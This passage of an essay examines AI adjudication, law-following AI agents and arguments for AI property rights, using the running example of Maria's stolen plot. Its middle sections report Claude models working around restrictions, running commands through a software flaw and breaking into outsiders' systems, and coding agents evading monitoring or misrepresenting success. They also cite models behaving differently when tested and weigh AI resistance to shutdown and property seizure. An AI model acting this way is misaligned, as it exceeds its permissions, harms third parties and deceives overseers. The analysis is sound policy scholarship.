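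The perfect score is strong evidence that the code matches the law, but it isn't a proof. No kernel can compare a program with an English sentence, so somebody has to judge whether the translation is faithful. In an experiment cited in *Closing the Loop* (2026), GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala, a programming language for statutes. Only 88.8% of the code followed the language's grammar, and grammatical code can still misstate the law. Comparing several translations would catch some errors, but not a misreading that all the translators share.

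A legislature could avoid the problem by enacting the code as law. Lawmakers would then be voting on code most of them couldn't read, and they would still need words like "careless" for situations they couldn't foresee.

When rules can be written as code, checking the code takes far less human work than checking the rulings. Lawyers can read 10,000 lines once, and a program can then apply them to 100 million cases. If Australia had published Robodebt's code, a welfare charity could have found the line that divided a year's income by 26 and warned the public before the government sent the first debt letter.

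The facts are harder to check. An AI adjudicator might prove that if the authority was forged and the last buyer was careless, the plot belongs to Maria. Lean can confirm that this conclusion follows from the law as coded, but not that the authority was forged or the buyer careless. If the adjudicator gets the facts wrong, it could award her land to someone else even though its proof is valid.

### Which disputes each method covers

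| Kind of dispute | Best available check | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations under fixed rules, such as tax, interest or shares of a fund | Bisection or machine-checked proof | Read the rules and confirm the data |
| Huge numbers of similar small claims | Random audit | Review a few hundred rulings from each group |
| Claims where the loser knows the facts and has a lot at stake | Appeal | Hear each case |
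| Disputes with more evidence than a judge can read | Debate, then a full hearing where the judge objects | Judge the debates and hold the hearings |

Premise 4 is wrong about rulings that only require calculation, because people who trust the rules and the data can check as many of them as they like. It's also mostly wrong about disputes over small, similar purchases. A customer can't learn from an audit whether the adjudicator was right about her own 30-cent dispute, but few people would want more than good evidence that such mistakes are rare.

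The premise is much stronger for disputes about what somebody did, knew or intended. Appeals can settle these, but human judges have time to hear only some of them, and debate isn't yet reliable enough to decide the rest. The premise is strongest for mistakes that people can't recognise even when they look at them directly, because audits, appeals and debates all end with a person's judgement.

Maria's agent can check the order of the fifteen sales in seconds, and a proof could show who owns the plot under each version of the facts. A person would need to decide whether the authority was forged and whether the last buyer was careless. With a building plot at stake, Maria has good reason to pay for an appeal, and she would have a much better chance of a timely hearing if software had already handled the arithmetic in other people's disputes.

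## Whether adjudication matters if AI systems obey the law, or if they do not

A human forger took Maria's plot, and the AI agents involved only carried out orders. A sceptic might say that if the AI systems themselves are what matter, worrying about courts is pointless. If AI systems reliably obey the law, there will be few disputes, and people can trust AI judges to decide them. If they don't, and they become as capable as many researchers expect, no court could enforce a ruling against them.

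The objection is partly right, since appeals and audits would do little against AI systems that could ignore them all at once. But obedience can be partial, and law-abiding parties can still have disputes.

### How an AI agent would follow the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, in *Law-Following AI* (2025), propose that AI agents should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman". They worry most about governments, because officials and agencies are often immune from lawsuits, so the threat of liability does little to deter them from giving unlawful orders.

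Earlier scholars mostly imagined programmers translating a few legal rules into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI models can read statutes and court decisions directly. An agent could find the relevant law, reason about it, keep up with changes and consult a human lawyer in hard cases. O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law impose duties on the agents themselves, much as it does on corporations.

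Developers could build in some of this through the documents they already use to shape their models. Kolt points out that the January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic's statement of how its model should behave, doesn't include obeying the law among its "hard constraints". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that one could in principle require every model's constitution to start with a section that takes precedence over the rest.

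More than forty scholars discussed the proposal at a workshop in Cambridge in August 2025. One idea reported in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) is that an agent should judge whether an action is legal by predicting what a court would do. Suppose someone offers an agent Maria's plot at 9:08, four minutes after the previous sale. The agent would estimate how likely a court is to find the buyer careless for not asking who owned the plot that morning, and would decline if the risk seemed too high.

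This method needs courts to keep deciding cases. An agent learns to predict rulings from earlier rulings, and if people stopped bringing new kinds of dispute to court, agents would have only one another's predictions to learn from. O'Keefe and colleagues say law has an advantage over morality because it has established ways to settle disagreements about its meaning. An AI system that follows the law therefore depends on someone to adjudicate.

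### What law-abiding agents would still dispute

Suppose every agent in Maria's case obeys the law. The forger lies to his agent, which examines the forged authority, finds nothing wrong and sells the plot. Each of the fifteen buyers' agents checks the register, which names the seller as the owner. No agent has knowingly done anything illegal, yet Maria and the last buyer both claim the plot, and a court faces the same questions as before.

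Honest agents can also disagree about the law. If two agents each predict a court's ruling correctly 95% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). If they run on the same model and make the same mistakes, they will never disagree, but both will follow a wrong reading in 5% of cases. A low number of disputes would therefore not necessarily mean a low number of mistakes, as with YouTube's undisputed claims.

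Some of these disagreements are about how to read a law. A textualist follows the law's words, while a purposivist considers its purpose. If a statute requires a seller to sign "in person", a textualist agent might reject a sale that Maria's agent signed with her key, and a purposivist agent might accept it because the key proves that she consented. O'Keefe and colleagues treat the choice between these approaches as a design decision. By making that choice, a developer in effect decides thousands of cases before they reach a court.

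The word "reasonable", which appears throughout the law, causes similar trouble. One proposal from the literature that the workshop discussed would call an AI system's conduct unreasonable if it causes injury more often than the combined rate for everyone, human or AI, who does the same thing. Suppose people make a harmful mistake in one land sale in 1,000, and AI agents in one in 10,000. If agents handle 90% of sales, the combined rate is about one in 5,300. An agent that errs once in 4,000 sales would fail this test, although it errs a quarter as often as a person. Even an agent willing to obey the law can't tell whether to use this standard or one that compares it only with people, so someone has to choose.

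Strict obedience could also create new disputes. People often object to perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as speed limits, and a rule that officials rarely enforce may do harm once software always applies it. Maria's agent might refuse to order her a garden shed because of a restriction from 1890 that all her neighbours ignore. She would then need a court to rule that the restriction no longer applied, or a legislature to abolish it.

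Obedient agents would still help a great deal. If they prevented 90% of disputes while transactions rose a thousandfold, and the escalation rate stayed the same, judges would receive 100 times as many cases as before instead of 1,000 times. The earlier example would then require 200,000 judges rather than two million, which is still far more than the original 2,000.

The objection also claims that people could trust AI judges who obeyed the law, but a law-abiding judge can still believe the wrong witness. People would also need to know that the judge was law-abiding. Kolt warns that highly capable agents might avoid open violations during tests while committing hidden ones that people can't easily detect, and that current models often recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. The first half of the objection therefore assumes a means of verification that, under premise 4,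 people lack.

### How well present systems comply

Present AI systems can be controlled to some extent, but they do not reliably obey. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude on real websites, some of which belonged to American government agencies. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form when it should not have, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its own browsing tool. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

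In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, and it left the name and contact fields blank. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases it found to be minimal, though IANS reports that the company has restricted some types of internet access for its models during testing.

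More serious incidents happened in tests of hacking ability, for which developers switch off some safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and internet access was turned on. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026).

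Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems. The evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. An agent's respect for the law depends on its beliefs about the facts. An agent that would never rob a real company might rob one it takes for a simulation, and a court would have to decide who was responsible. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a case. Anthropic then searched 481 million and found no others as severe.

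AI agents seem to behave better in ordinary use, but not perfectly. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with AI agents that write software. About 2% contained a severe case of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained a severe case of misrepresenting success. Few of these would be grounds for a lawsuit. But if agents misrepresented their work in 2% of transactions, and one such case in a hundred led to a legal claim, imperfect compliance would produce one dispute per 5,000 transactions, twice the rate in the earlier example, and so more work for courts.

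Courts can also still enforce rulings against today's systems, because each has a developer or operator whom a judge can fine or order to disconnect it. Whether that will last is harder to say. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued in August that catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing aims people didn't intend) was unlikely, partly because the models probably couldn't do much harm in secret. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

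If they are right, courts may become less able to control AI systems as the systems improve. The review is only partly independent evidence, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked solely from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication or redacted any passage, though it redacted nothing.

### Whether AI systems would need secure property

The second half of the objection assumes that AI systems strong enough to ignore a court would want to. Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that they might have good reason not to. He would let AI systems earn wages and own property, so that they'd have something to lose if property became insecure.

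His main example is Alaska, where private and state wealth totals about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. In his view they refrain mainly because everyone else would then wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. If AI systems robbed people, the same fear would follow. The argument doesn't require AI systems to like people or need their work. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips might prefer to earn money and buy them if it couldn't win a revolution alone.

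In Filan's interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi gives Soviet Russia after 1917 as part of his evidence. He says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40% when the Bolsheviks seized factories and farm produce. A civil war was going on at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the decline the seizures caused. The Bolsheviks also took from the people who were growing the grain and running the factories. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if AI systems took from people who no longer produced anything.

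Filan objects that property rights are useful because they encourage people to work and invest, so AI systems could keep them for everyone who does useful work and take them away from everyone who doesn't. AI systems that still did useful work would have no reason to treat this as a threat.

Assadi replies that most AI systems will themselves become obsolete. Suppose there are three grades of AI, and the weakest can see that better ones will replace it. It will have savings by then and be in the same position as people are now, so it won't want a rule that the useless lose their property. Filan finds this plausible but notes that it holds only if AI progress continues long after people stop being useful. An AI that could keep upgrading itself might never expect to be obsolete. The strongest AI systems would also have more reason to rob weaker ones, because they could run copies of themselves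 on the stolen computers. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could respond by refusing to work or destroying the computers.

The argument depends on how much risk the precedent adds, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AI systems own 90% of all property and people own 10%. If the AI systems take the people's share, they will own everything, but the precedent adds some risk that they will later lose it all. They gain on average only if that added risk is below 10% (since 100 × 0.9 = 90). If people own just 1%, the threshold falls to 1%, so even a slight fear of the precedent would deter the AI systems. But if the AI systems are sure that "those who produce nothing" will never describe them, the added risk is zero and they gain by taking any amount.

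Filan also argues that if setting a good precedent mattered so much, people would spare pigs in the hope that AI systems would later spare people, and most don't. Assadi answers that most people have never thought about this, whereas every AI system will know that more capable ones are coming.

History offers some support for both. Assadi compares people to a man selling ice cream on a beach. The man doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, but Amazon leaves his stock alone because they share a legal system. But Assadi also discusses how Andrew Jackson's government stripped the Cherokees of their land despite its treaties with them. He argues that this was a mistake because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises. Still, white Americans kept trusting their own land titles, so a property system can survive after excluding a whole group.

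Assadi accepts that his argument fails if a single AI system rapidly outgrows everyone else, since that system would have no one to reassure. He puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%. His argument would also fail if AI systems could coordinate perfectly, or if they adopted property rights for AI systems alone.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, base their argument on trade rather than on fear of precedent. Today a company owns its AI system and can shut it down or retrain it if it has the wrong goals. A sufficiently capable system would therefore have reason to resist, and people would have reason to strike first. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither attacked.

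Salib and Goldstein would try to prevent conflict between people and AI systems by giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for wrongs. A court can enforce a small contract, such as one that exchanges computing time for a cancer drug, because society survives if someone breaks it. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because no court would be left to enforce it after a successful attack. Threats of punishment wouldn't help much either, since an AI system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose.

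In Filan's interview *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib explains how a court changes incentives. Without law, a buyer who takes goods without paying might gain 5 units. If the seller can sue, the buyer ends up with only 2, less than an honest purchase would bring, so both sides usually keep their promises without going to court.

The gains from repeated trade can then outweigh the gains from war. Suppose an AI system gains 10 units a year from trading with people, and each year there is a 5% chance that the trade ends for some unrelated reason. Its expected total is 200 (10/0.05), so it wouldn't give up the trade to seize property worth 100. But if trade brings in only 2 units a year, the expected total is 40, and the system gains more by seizing the property.

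The argument therefore holds only if people still have something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein expect this to last longer than many think. An AI that earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs may pay a person $20 an hour to inspect deliveries, even if it could inspect them better itself. But it has reason to do so only while running another copy of itself costs more than $20 an hour. Assadi's argument is stronger on this point because it applies even when nobody wants to hire people.

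### Whose courts these arguments would protect

Both arguments give AI systems a reason to want some courts, but not necessarily courts that people can check. Assadi's argument requires the weaker AI systems to see that the stronger ones respect human property, but the weaker systems could see this from a register and rulings written in a form that no person understands. They might not be alarmed by a court that wrongly ruled against people in a small share of cases, since his argument is about the seizure of everything a group owns. People could lose a little each year without any event that looked like a precedent for such a seizure.

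Trade gives AI systems a somewhat better reason to keep courts that people can check. If Maria can't tell whether a court will make an AI buyer pay, she may refuse to sell or insist on payment before she delivers. An AI system that wants to buy from her therefore gains by offering a court she trusts. But a court could win her trust through persuasive opinions without giving her good grounds for it. The incentive also covers only dealings that AI systems want, so it does little for someone who claims compensation from an AI system and has nothing to sell.

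AI systems might not need many courts among themselves, either. Salib says that reputation does much to keep ordinary trade honest, and that a thousand times as many courts would slow the economy. He also thinks that reputation alone works best in small communities whose members deal with one another repeatedly. If AI agents could instantly share records of every past deal, reputation might work among millions of them, with courts used only rarely, when reputation fails. People would then depend on the courts more than the agents would.

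People would be safer if AI systems had to use the same property register and courts that people use. An AI system that owned land would then have its own reason to object if the register accepted forged authorizations. Separate courts for AI agents would be faster and cheaper, but AI systems could then let the human courts decay without losing anything themselves.

### When AI systems help to make the law

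Even shared courts protect people only if people can still understand the law those courts apply. AI systems already help write it. Kolt notes that a Brazilian city used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that five Anthropic employees and "several Claude models" helped write Claude's constitution. An agent that influences the rules governing it might loosen them, for instance by drafting more lenient cryptocurrency regulations to ease its own transactions. Obeying the law would then constrain the agent less than it appears to, because the agent would have helped choose the rules.

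Changing the law too quickly could do harm even if every new rule were an improvement. Suppose an AI system revised the law on good-faith buyers every ten minutes as it learned from new cases. The sales of Maria's plot took just under an hour, so they would fall under about six versions of the law. A buyer at 9:22 might lack the protection that a buyer at 9:18 had. Kolt argues that rules that adapt in real time lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and amount to arbitrary power.

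A legislature could require every new rule to appear in ordinary language and wait 90 days before taking effect. That would give people time to read it, but it would also delay fixes to bad rules. The requirement would not help if the rules were too numerous to read or their reasoning too strange to follow. Kolt quotes a warning that people could lose the ability to take part in such a legal system as "autonomous agents". He is also wary of giving AI systems full legal rights, because corporations have used theirs to shape the law in their own favour.

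The law can also change while its words stay the same. O'Keefe and colleagues describe research in which both jurors and AI models, when judging negligence, gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost or effectiveness. Maria's agent checks the register once an hour, far more often than almost any landowner does today. But if most owners' agents came to check once a second, an AI adjudicator could find Maria careless and let the last buyer keep her plot.
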